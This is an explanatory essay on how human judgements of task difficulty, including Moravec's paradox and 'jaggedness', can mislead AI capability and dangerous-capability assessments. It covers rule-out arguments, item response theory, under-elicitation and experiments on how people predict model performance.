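# How human intuitions about task difficulty distort AI capability assessments

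## What a capability assessment infers from task difficulty

A capability assessment is a judgement of what an AI system can do. AI companies, government institutes and independent evaluators make these assessments to compare systems and to decide what safeguards a new one needs. They test the system on some tasks and infer from the results how well it would do on tasks that nobody tested. Much of that inference depends on assumptions about which tasks are hard.

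Evaluators mostly judge a task's difficulty by how hard people find it. They consider a task hard if most adults fail it and easy if a child can do it. AI systems do not reliably follow this ranking, a mismatch known as Moravec's paradox. An evaluator who relies on the human ranking can therefore misinterpret a test's results even after scoring every answer accurately.

### How evaluators test a model

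Most of the systems being assessed are large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that respond to a written instruction, called a prompt. To test a model, an evaluator gives it a set of tasks and grades its responses. A published set of tasks is called a benchmark, and each task in it is called an item.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes the steps of an evaluation in order. The evaluator first decides the test's purpose, then defines the ability it should measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions. The evaluator next chooses the items, words the prompts, and sets the model's settings and the grading rules. After a small trial run to catch bugs, the evaluator runs every item, preferably several times, because the same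 model can answer the same question differently each time.

A benchmark score covers only the questions on the benchmark, and people usually want to know more than that. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US standards agency NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on that fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because the benchmark is only one sample from that wider set. A clear difference between two models on the benchmark may therefore be too uncertain to establish a difference on similar questions in general.

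Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, think that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already holds some theory of what capability is. The usual theory, which evaluators seldom state, is that capability equals the average score, every question is equally informative, and every mistake is random.

The gap between the task tested and the ability inferred is widest in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do serious harm or help someone do it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes these evaluations as measuring performance on proxy tasks to judge whether a system is near a capability threshold that would make severe harm possible. Evaluators use proxies because carrying out the real tasks would be unethical. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) accepts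 that reason but warns that results on proxy tasks do not always predict results on real ones. It proposes measuring how similar two tasks are, and extending a result only after the proxy has predicted performance on other tasks within a stated range of similarity.

### Human difficulty and model difficulty

Human difficulty is how hard a task is for people, which researchers measure by the share who fail it or the time it takes them. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) measured the share who fail by giving school mathematics problems to adults recruited online and counting the wrong answers to each problem. Model difficulty is how hard the same task is for AI models, measured by how often they fail it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) computes it by averaging many models' scores on an item, so a lower average means a harder item.

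Each difficulty figure depends on which people or models were tested. Human difficulty is different for working biologists than for the general public, and model difficulty changes with each generation of models. The same paper reports that many items it examined no longer challenge models released after June 2024.

A task's difficulty for people can differ from its difficulty for AI models. NIST estimated the difficulty of a set of advanced science questions from the answers of 22 models, and the estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question-writers had assigned. The labels may also have misjudged how hard the questions were for people.

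### Where a judgement of difficulty enters

Assumptions about difficulty first affect an assessment when evaluators choose the tasks. The International Network's guide tells evaluators to check that a benchmark's range of difficulty suits its purpose, because items that every model passes or every model fails cannot distinguish one model from another. Before any model has attempted the items, though, evaluators can only guess how difficult they will be. If they base that guess on what humans find difficult, they leave out tasks that look trivial or hopeless, and so miss any seemingly trivial tasks that models fail and any seemingly hopeless ones that models pass.

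Evaluators also rank tasks by difficulty. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) describe how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable risk of helping with cyberattacks. They advise starting with the "easiest" routes to harm, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. One of their examples is a model that helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. If the model cannot help even there, they reason, other areas are unlikely to be of high concern. This inference depends heavily on which routes are judged easiest, and that ranking comes from prior research and expert opinion.

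Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. It takes time and money, so evaluators limit how much they do. Goemans and colleagues would accept limited elicitation when the attackers in question are unsophisticated. For skilled attackers, they would require repeated rounds of new prompts, software tools and training until the gains shrink. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a policy in May 2025 that used preliminary assessments to decide whether a model needed comprehensive testing at all.

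Rationing effort on tasks that seem too hard is reasonable, but it can make a wrong guess about difficulty look correct. An evaluator who believes a task is beyond a model makes a few simple attempts, sees them fail and stops. The failures may only reflect under-elicitation, which means testing a model in a way that shows less than it can do. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if an evaluator refines the prompts on the same items that produce the final score. The International Network therefore recommends separate sets of items: a handful for exploring, roughly 70–80% of the rest for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% kept unseen until the end.

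In the last step of an assessment, the evaluator decides what the AI's passes and failures imply about tasks that weren't tested. Experiments suggest that people rely heavily on how hard tasks are for humans at this stage, and treat an AI's failure on an easy task as especially strong evidence against its abilities. This reasoning has a standard form in dangerous-capability evaluations.

### The rule-out argument

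A rule-out argument infers that a model cannot do a dangerous task because it failed a test that was thought to be easier. Written out, it runs like this:

1. Some harm would require a model to do task H, which evaluators cannot safely run.
2. Task E is safe to run, and it is easier than H.
3. The evaluators tried properly to get the model to do E.
4. The model failed E.
5. A model that fails E would also fail H.
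6. So the model cannot do H.

Step 3 is a claim about elicitation, and evaluators can support it by documenting what they tried. The conclusion depends on Step 5, which more work on E alone cannot establish. Goemans and colleagues include the same condition in their template, where proxy tasks are adequate if a model's failure to reach the threshold on them implies that the risk in question is of no concern.

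There are two quite different grounds for believing step 5. The first is that E is a piece of H. A commenter in *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, describes "yellow-line" tests that are cheaper than the full "red-line" tests but have the property that any model failing the cheap version would fail the full one. The example is a test with one step left out, the registration of a misspelt web address. Here the premise comes close to being a matter of logic. If a model cannot do the job with a step removed, it should not manage the job with the step put back. (It might still have another route to H that avoids E altogether, so even this is not quite airtight.)

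The other ground is that E predicts H without being part of it. Goemans and colleagues also accept this, and suggest two ways to support it. Experts can estimate how well a given kind of attacker would do on the test, or experimenters can give the test to people of known skill and record their scores. Both methods measure how hard tasks are for people. They show that a person who fails E is unlikely to manage H, and assessors then apply that finding to a model.

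Anthropic used to describe its evaluations by whether they could "rule out" or "rule in" a threshold. Its April 2026 report on the model Claude Mythos Preview gives those terms less emphasis. The model had reached the ceiling on many of the company's most concrete tests, so the assessment relied on noisy trends and the impressions of staff who had used the model. A rule-out argument starts from a task the model failed, and strong models fail fewer tasks. Judgements about difficulty still affect the assessment through staff impressions, where they are harder to inspect.

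### The item response formula

Step 5 is too strict as it stands, because capable test-takers sometimes slip on easy items. Item response theory, a statistical model that psychologists developed for human exams, replaces the strict implication with a probability:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Ability is a number inferred from the test-taker's whole pattern of right and wrong answers, and difficulty is a number on the same scale for each item. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. When ability equals difficulty, the power is zero and exp gives 1, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has a one-half chance of success. The letter a stands for discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises around that point. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applies the formula to models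 answering medical questions, where a question with a high a sharply separates stronger models from weaker ones.

Suppose a = 1 and a test-taker is equally likely to have high ability (+1) or low ability (−1). If the test-taker fails one item, the evaluator should use the formula to find the chance of failure at each ability level, then use Bayes' rule to calculate the new probability of high ability.

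| Item failed | Chance of failing, ability +1 | Chance of failing, ability −1 | Chance of high ability after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty −2 (easy) | 4.7% | 26.9% | about 15% |
| Difficulty +2 (hard) | 73.1% | 95.3% | about 43% |

Failing the easy item lowers the chance of high ability from 50% to 4.7 / (4.7 + 26.9), or about 15%, because a strong test-taker almost never fails it. Nearly everyone fails the hard item, so failing it lowers the chance only to about 43%. Passing the hard item raises the chance to about 85%, while passing the easy one raises it only to about 57%. Dreyfuss and Raux build the same property into their model of how people judge performance.

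Discrimination (a) matters as much as difficulty. Failing the easy item lowers the chance of high ability only to about 40% when a = 0.3, but to below 1% when a = 3. This spread in a is realistic, because *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted the formula to models' responses on eight safety benchmarks and found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each.

An evaluator is right to mark a model down sharply for failing an item that seems easy, provided the item is easy for the model.

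### When the model's order differs

Suppose an item has a difficulty of −2 for people but +2 for the model, and the evaluator uses the human figure. After the model fails the item, the evaluator puts the chance that the model has high ability at 15%, when the correct figure is 43%.

The error grows when the evaluator predicts how the model will do on a second task. Suppose this task is dangerous, hard for people (+2) and easy for the model (−2). Averaging over the two levels of ability, the evaluator predicts about an 8% chance of success, when the correct figure is about 83%. More testing of the same kind does little to correct the prediction and makes the evaluator more confident in it. After three failures on similarly mislabelled items, the prediction falls to about 5%, while the correct figure is still about 80%.

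This example favors the rule-out argument because it keeps a single scale of ability and only swaps the labels, but there may be no single scale. Dreyfuss and Raux note that their model requires one consistent ranking of tasks for all test-takers, and that whether AI systems have such a ranking is largely an open question. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) proposes checking this with a measure called "generality", which captures whether an AI system is consistently good at easy problems and bad at difficult ones. If a system has low generality, its failure on an easy item is only weak evidence that it will fail on harder ones.

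Jo and Wilson raise the separate problem that theories of human testing treat errors as random noise, whereas AI models' errors shift systematically with question phrasing, question format and model settings. Twenty failures under one badly chosen prompt may therefore provide little more evidence than a single failure.

Human difficulty is still of some use in assessing AI. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that human and AI errors are correlated, given a good proxy for difficulty, and so rejects the objection that difficulty works very differently in people and in AI. Its evidence includes simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, where models' performance follows measured difficulty along much the same curve as the formula above. This gives some support to ranking tasks within one family. But a rule-out argument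 often has to compare tasks from different families, where a good proxy is much harder to find. This is one reason researchers now try to fit difficulty scales to data.

A wrong ranking can lead an evaluator to underestimate or overestimate a model. The evaluator may see the model fail a task that looks easy, or never seriously test it on one that looks impossible, and conclude that it can't do something it can. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, this error lets a developer release the model without the safeguards it needs. The evaluator may also see the model pass a task that people find very hard and assume that it can do the simpler parts of the job. A company that relied on the model for that job would discover the mistake when the model failed at one of those parts. With the same mislabelled pair of tasks, success on the one that looks hard would lead the evaluator to expect success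 on the one that looks easy about 92% of the time, when the correct figure would be about 17%.

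## Moravec's paradox and the evidence for it

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known statement that AI's strengths differ from human ones. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it is fairly easy to get computers to show "adult level performance" at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had written two years earlier that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker summed up 35 years of AI research as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

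Moravec compared a few tasks, but Pinker's wording sounds like a rule for all tasks, and much of the later disagreement is about that rule.

### Moravec's explanation

The observation came out of early robotics. Moravec (1991) recounts in *The Universal Robot* that by 1965 programs could prove geometry theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers so that such programs could deal with the physical world directly. The pure reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed completely. The gap remained two decades later. Carnegie Mellon University had computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move the pieces would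 have been complex and unreliable.

Moravec estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow fields such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, survival depended on seeing and moving, so natural selection organized large parts of the brain to do both efficiently. People overlook the resulting skill because everyone has it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thinks people are not very good at it in any absolute sense. They had no way to notice this until they could compare themselves with computers. If that is right, people find chess hard because of how human brains evolved, and it need not be hard for a machine.

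### Erdil's weaker version

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) makes the more careful claim that a task's difficulty for humans "at best weakly correlates" with its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they didn't match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

Erdil, writing for the research group Epoch AI, also revises the evolutionary explanation. A skill's age alone cannot explain why it is hard for computers, because basic communication is very old and computers still exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must have strongly improved survival or reproduction. Sight and movement meet both conditions, but communication fails the second because being good at it helps little when the rest of the species is bad at it.

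Moravec described the sensory and motor parts of the brain as encoding a billion years of experience. Erdil thinks this cannot be literally true. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take around 100 terabytes to describe, but the human genome holds only about 400 megabytes. Evolution could therefore have shaped the brain's layout and its way of learning, but each person has to learn the details of seeing and walking within a lifetime.

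Erdil argues that people misjudge these skills because heavy selection leaves little variation between individuals, and people judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed everyone else. Nearly everyone walks well, so walking looks easy. This suggests that the wider the gap between the median person and the best, given equal training, the sooner AI should take over the task. Erdil expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and parts of senior management early. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would be automated later.

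A commenter on the post doubts that there is any paradox to explain, arguing that people call walking easy only because they cannot remember the early years they spent learning it. This depends partly on how difficulty for humans is measured, since walking is very easy if measured by the share of people who fail, but much less so if measured by the time they need to learn. Another commenter replies that "easy" refers to the chance of success after ordinary effort, and that almost everyone with a normal upbringing learns to walk.

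### Narayanan's objection

None of this shows that the pattern exists across tasks in general. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, points out that nobody has tested it. A fair test would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, and plot the two against each other. The usual evidence is a list of striking examples, and Narayanan argues that the way researchers find those examples would produce the pattern by itself.

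A huge number of tasks are easy for both people and AI, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, and programmers handle thousands of them every day without remark. Tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or picking hit songs, also get little attention, because hardly anyone makes progress on them. Researchers concentrate on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. Soccer is easy for people and hard for AI, and it is a good test of progress because human players prove that it can be done. Searching the web is hard for people and easy for computers, which makes it worth a lot of money.

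The effect can be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that human and AI difficulty match on 800 of 1,000 tasks, and that researchers discuss 5% of those 800 and 80% of the other 200. Human and AI difficulty would then differ on 80% of the tasks discussed, but on only 20% of all tasks.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 400 tasks, 20 discussed | 100 tasks, 80 discussed |
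| Hard for people | 100 tasks, 80 discussed | 400 tasks, 20 discussed |

A standard measure of correlation for such a table, the phi coefficient, runs from −1 to +1. Because every row and column here has the same total, phi is the product of the two matching counts minus the product of the two mismatched counts, divided by the square of that total:

All tasks: (400 × 400 − 100 × 100) / 500² = +0.6

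Discussed tasks: (20 × 20 − 80 × 80) / 100² = −0.6

Someone who knew only the discussed tasks would think that four in five tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI, but across all 1,000 tasks, four in five of those that are hard for people are also hard for AI. The discussed tasks also don't help with forecasting, because researchers can place a task in one of the interesting cells only after they know how AI does on it. Narayanan therefore denies that the paradox has any predictive power.

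Narayanan's argument shows that the familiar examples cannot establish a negative correlation. It does not show that the true correlation is positive, since he has not sampled tasks either. It is unclear what a fair sample would be, because there is no agreed list of all tasks, and anyone could raise the correlation by adding a few thousand trivial sums to a list. Some researchers have measured the correlation within particular benchmarks.

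### What the objection leaves standing

Pinker's rule that what is hard for people is easy for AI does not hold. Predicting stock prices is hard for both, and there are many other counterexamples.

Erdil's claim that human difficulty is an unreliable guide is much better supported. Even in the invented table, where the correlation is strongly positive, using human difficulty to predict AI difficulty would give the wrong answer for 200 tasks in 1,000. That error rate might be tolerable when choosing office software, but it is high for a rule-out argument, which can rest on a single comparison between two tasks. Evaluators also spend little time on tasks like tic-tac-toe, so mismatches may be far more common among the tasks they do assess. Erdil still rejects the extreme view that human and AI difficulty are unrelated, arguing that brains and artificial neural networks work in fundamentally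 similar ways.

The evolutionary explanation could be wrong even if the mismatch is real, and Narayanan finds it dubious. When Moravec wrote that reasoning was easy for computers, the evidence was programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planner that worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs do well where someone has specified all the rules, as in chess, but break down quickly elsewhere, because open-ended reasoning needs common sense. Moravec knew about this weakness and mentioned in 1991 that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. But common sense is one of the abilities that are hard for AI according to the paradox. Narayanan therefore suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities underneath it.

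### Tasks that stopped being hard for AI

Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until around 2012 and 2013, when deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, sharply improved object recognition. People then stopped citing vision as an example, although models still get some simple visual questions wrong. According to Narayanan, researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, but still needed to run them on graphics chips. Moravec did not anticipate this success. *The Universal Robot* lists neural nets among several fads that produced showcase demonstrations and then stalled on real problems.

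AI has also improved at mathematics. In January 2026, Narayanan described AI reasoning that could replace human experts in open-ended fields, such as law and scientific research, as "still very much unsolved". Later that year, AI models solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics, although language models had struggled with basic arithmetic four years earlier (Lee, 2026, *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*).

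This counts against Narayanan's broader view that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth, and in favor of Erdil, who had expected AI to become good at mathematics early. It fits better with Narayanan's other suggestion, that AI reasoning stalls where nothing can check the answers. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a computer language that lets a machine verify each step, so a company can train a model on millions of attempts and score them automatically. Nobody can do that for legal arguments. Narayanan's description has held up well so far for law. Lee reports that lawyers use AI, but that it does not seem close to transforming their profession as it is transforming mathematics and programming.

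Both subjects moved from the table's right-hand column to the left. Vision is no longer an example of the paradox, because it is now fairly easy for AI as well as easy for people. The famous mathematical problems, which were hard for everyone, have become an example because they are now within reach of AI. Any list of tasks that are hard for AI therefore needs a date, including Narayanan's. Narayanan concedes that a breakthrough in reasoning or robotics could come at any time, and warns that people who regard robotics as permanently hard are taking "false comfort".

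### Robots in late 2026

Robotics is the main remaining example of the paradox, though robots now do some physical tasks well and others poorly. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Yet no robot can reliably do a load of laundry from basket to ironing board, according to The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). A running track is predictable, but a shirt may be inside out or tangled in a towel, and it changes shape as soon as the robot lifts a corner. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* reports that robots also struggle to untangle cables and chop vegetables.

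Even Moravec underestimated how hard household chores would be for robots. *The Universal Robot* predicted that robots would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients between 2000 and 2010, and that human-like reasoning would arrive last, in the 2030s.

Evolution does not explain the split very well. Running is far older than folding shirts or hammering nails, so on the simplest reading of Moravec it should be harder to build. A defender could answer that folding relies on touch and grip, which are also very old. Lee's explanation is that engineers can simulate running accurately. The robotics company Figure trained a virtual robot to walk, collecting years' worth of practice in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without further adjustment. This works because a floor does not react to what the robot does, whereas a hammer shifts in the hand. If the simulation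 gets the friction slightly wrong, the robot learns a grip that fails on a real hammer. Roboticists call this mismatch the sim-to-real gap.

Where simulation fails, companies need recordings of real movements, and these are scarce. The language model GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) taken from the internet, and Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that no comparable public collection of data exists for robots. A common way to make recordings is to have a person steer a robot through a task while it records its motions. Each example requires a robot and a worker, and the worker often cannot feel what the robot is touching. The Open X-Embodiment project has pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot.

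More money can reduce these obstacles of cost and data, so housework may not be a permanent limit on AI. The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) predicts that humanoids will arrive sooner than most people think, perhaps in the home first, but Lee doubts that general-purpose robots will be ready for wide commercial use in the next few years. Sales figures do little to settle the question. Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research count cited in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, but theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth. Videos are even weaker evidence, because a robot doing a backflip is usually controlled remotely by a person or following a preprogrammed routine, as Black (2026) warns in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*.

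### Jaggedness

Researchers and commentators now more often speak of jaggedness, meaning that a model does some hard tasks well and some easy ones badly. People can use the term without accepting an evolutionary explanation or assuming that the gaps are mainly in perception and movement. Lee uses the sim-to-real gap to explain jaggedness in office work too. Programming has exact rules, so what a model learns in training carries over to the job, but most professions involve dealing with people, whom nobody can simulate well.

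The gaps also move as models improve. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, which leaves out the physical tasks Moravec had in mind. Mollick thinks the remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors. He asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, in a form people would enjoy. The model did work that Mollick thinks would have taken people months, and checks found no major errors. But its first version was a dreary fifteen-week website with tests, and its second was a children's game about ringing bells. It also confidently explained the rhythm of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had not identified any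 of the problems itself.

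## Experiments on how people predict AI performance

Jaggedness would not distort an assessment if the assessor knew that human difficulty was a poor guide to that model and stopped relying on it. To test whether people do this, several experiments have asked them to predict an AI's answers, bet on its success or decide which work to give it. Most found that people judge AI much as they would judge a person. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection, the assumption that what predicts success or failure in people also predicts it in AI.

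### Predicting ChatGPT's answers to school mathematics

To measure human difficulty and model difficulty separately, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren, ranging from fourth grade to high school. Adults recruited online answered 67% correctly, and the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82%. ChatGPT's errors had no detectable relation to human difficulty, which explained only 0.2% of the variation in whether it was right. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that almost everyone solved.

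In the main experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's performance and another 222 predicted the performance of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried to solve ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the person, had solved each one. Accurate estimates earned a small bonus. The researchers never mentioned human test-takers to the first group or AI to the second, and they never described any problem as easy or hard.

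Both groups expected worse results on problems that people find harder. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, the predicted chance of success fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 points for a person. Perfect predictions would have shown almost no change for ChatGPT and a 10-point fall for a person, because difficulty here is the share of people who fail. Participants therefore gave human difficulty too much weight when predicting ChatGPT's performance and too little when predicting people's. They gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, but its actual success rate was around 80% on both.

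The researchers describe projection with a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty

At λ = 0 a person judges AI difficulty correctly, and at λ = 1 the person treats it as identical to human difficulty. The gentler slope for ChatGPT could reflect a λ of about one half, but it could also arise because people expect computers to be good at mathematics, and a very strong test-taker should do fairly well even on hard problems. To test the second explanation, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people's performance. The slope of these participants' predictions for other people was −0.35, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT. Participants may therefore have projected human difficulty almost completely onto ChatGPT while considering it a very able test-taker.

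Human difficulty can be a reasonable first guess for someone who knows little about a model. It matters more whether people correct the guess when they see how the model performs.

### What people learned from one result

In the next part of the experiment, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a very hard problem, saw that it had either solved or failed a different problem, and then revised their estimate. The second problem was either very easy or very hard for people.

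If people apply the item response formula using human difficulty, their estimates should change most after success on a hard problem or failure on an easy one, and they did. Based on the fitted slopes, success on a hard problem raised estimates by about 13 percentage points more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. When participants judged a person instead, the differences were about 16 and 11 points.

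The effect of failures on judgements of AI was thus real but fairly small. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest two explanations for why successes mattered more. Failures on easy and hard problems may differ less in what they reveal about ability than successes do. Or participants may have reasoned directly from one problem to a similar one. The problem they were predicting was always hard, so a success on a hard problem was evidence about both ability and similar problems, while a failure on an easy problem was evidence from a different kind of problem. If the second explanation is right, the result is partly a product of the experiment's design. But rule-out arguments also use failure on an easier task to predict performance on a harder one.

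### Choosing between a person and an AI

Participants saw only one result, so they might have corrected themselves if they had seen more. Dreyfuss and Raux first worked out in theory what happens when a manager assigns easy and hard tasks to people or to AI and watches the results. A manager who fully projects human difficulty onto AI thinks of ability as a single number. If AI beats people on the hard tasks, this manager concludes that it is more able in general and gives it the easy tasks too. Such a manager never settles on using AI for only one kind of task, even when that would be best, but can always settle on using no AI, because a manager who never tries it never sees evidence against a low opinion of it. An evaluator who skips a test because the task looks too hard for AI has much the same problem.

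They then tested part of this theory on 117 people. Participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to a person or to an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Half were grade-school problems, which people solved 78% of the time, and half were high-school problems, which people solved 23% of the time. The AI solved both kinds 66% of the time. At the end, participants chose whether a person or the AI would do ten more problems of each kind.

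About half the participants saw an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and typed out its sample answers. The others saw the same AI described as a "black box", without any human features. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI all the problems at the end, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best choice was to give the AI only the hard problems, which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group did.

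The fall in blanket adoption is the better supported of these results. It also appeared in an earlier sample of 309 people, although the black-box description did not increase the share making the best choice there. The researchers think many participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they labeled the school levels clearly for the second sample. The black-box description also lowered people's opinion of the AI in general, but the effect on blanket adoption remained after the researchers controlled for participants' initial opinions. Giving the AI every problem was not a very large mistake. At the stated success rates, it yields about 13.2 correct answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best choice and 10.1 for using only people.

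### Unhelpful answers from a parenting chatbot

People also judge an AI's mistakes by whether a human might have made them. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey compiled a set of questions and answers from parenting books and articles, and staff then checked them. When a user asks a question, Dewey finds the closest match in the set and shows its answer. The answers are good, but Dewey sometimes picks the answer to the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where to install one or discuss brands of baby food. Both answers are useless to the parent, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

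The researchers showed five real exchanges to each of 905 people who were parents or expecting a child. Everyone saw the same three useful answers, followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were understandable misreadings for one group and strange ones for the other. Separate groups of parents had rated the two sets as equally useless but not equally reasonable.

The strange mistakes reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable mistakes did, and reduced their trust by 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of articles. After strange mistakes, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% after understandable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the people who saw strange mistakes used it (about 6 people), compared with 3.3% of those who saw understandable ones (about 15). Because these numbers are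 so small, the evidence on use is much weaker than the evidence on trust.

This experiment concerns similarity of meaning, not difficulty, but people make the same kind of error. A person who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would probably be unreliable in general. Dewey was usually accurate, and its strange answers came from the way it matched text. Interviewed in *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025), Raux suggests that companies could give more weight in training to the mistakes that most damage trust. That might make a model's failures easier to predict, but it could also leave users trusting a model that fails just as often.

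### Generalizing from one question to another

Dreyfuss and Raux mostly studied mathematics. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports a broader survey, which covered 79 sets of test questions in subjects such as law, chemistry and moral reasoning. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements.

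For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change people's estimates of whether it would get the other right. For example, a right answer about a television sitcom did not affect whether people expected the model to do arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and concentrated the survey on those. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that did not, BERT correctly identified the one that did about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule that considered only whether the model's first answer was right. BERT's accuracy suggests that people generalize in fairly regular ways.

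People changed their estimates more often after wrong answers than after right ones, with an average predicted probability of a change of 46% versus 32%. This pattern resembles the first step of a rule-out argument. For example, a right answer to a basic question about color would hardly affect expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer would be more likely to lower them. Vafa and colleagues caution that this is their interpretation of particular examples and does not hold in every case.

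According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), participants were good at predicting whether a person who had answered one question correctly would also get a related one right, but much worse at predicting this for language models.

A more capable model can even produce worse results because of this. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who tries the first model sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic. After seeing the second model do multivariable calculus, the same user gives it all three kinds of problem. If the three kinds are equally common, the first model is right every time it is used, and the second is right only two-thirds of the time.

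To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's confidence matched their answers. For each question the score is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is people's confidence that it will be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A larger α represents a more cautious user. At α = 1 the user relies on the model whenever b is above 50%, and at α = 99 only when b is above 99%. The researchers then divide by the total weight, so that scores run from 0 to 1.

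| Confidence the user requires | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% level and the worst at the 99% level. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

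The comparison supports only the more limited claim that people were hardly better at anticipating GPT-4's failures than those of much weaker models. At the 99% level, correct answers barely affect the score, so it is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong. GPT-4's score corresponds to about 62% confidence on those questions, and Alpaca's to about 61%. Dividing by the total weight also removes nearly all the credit GPT-4 would get for making fewer mistakes. The confidence figures are estimates from BERT, because nobody surveyed people about each of the eight models.

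### Consultants using GPT-4 in 2023

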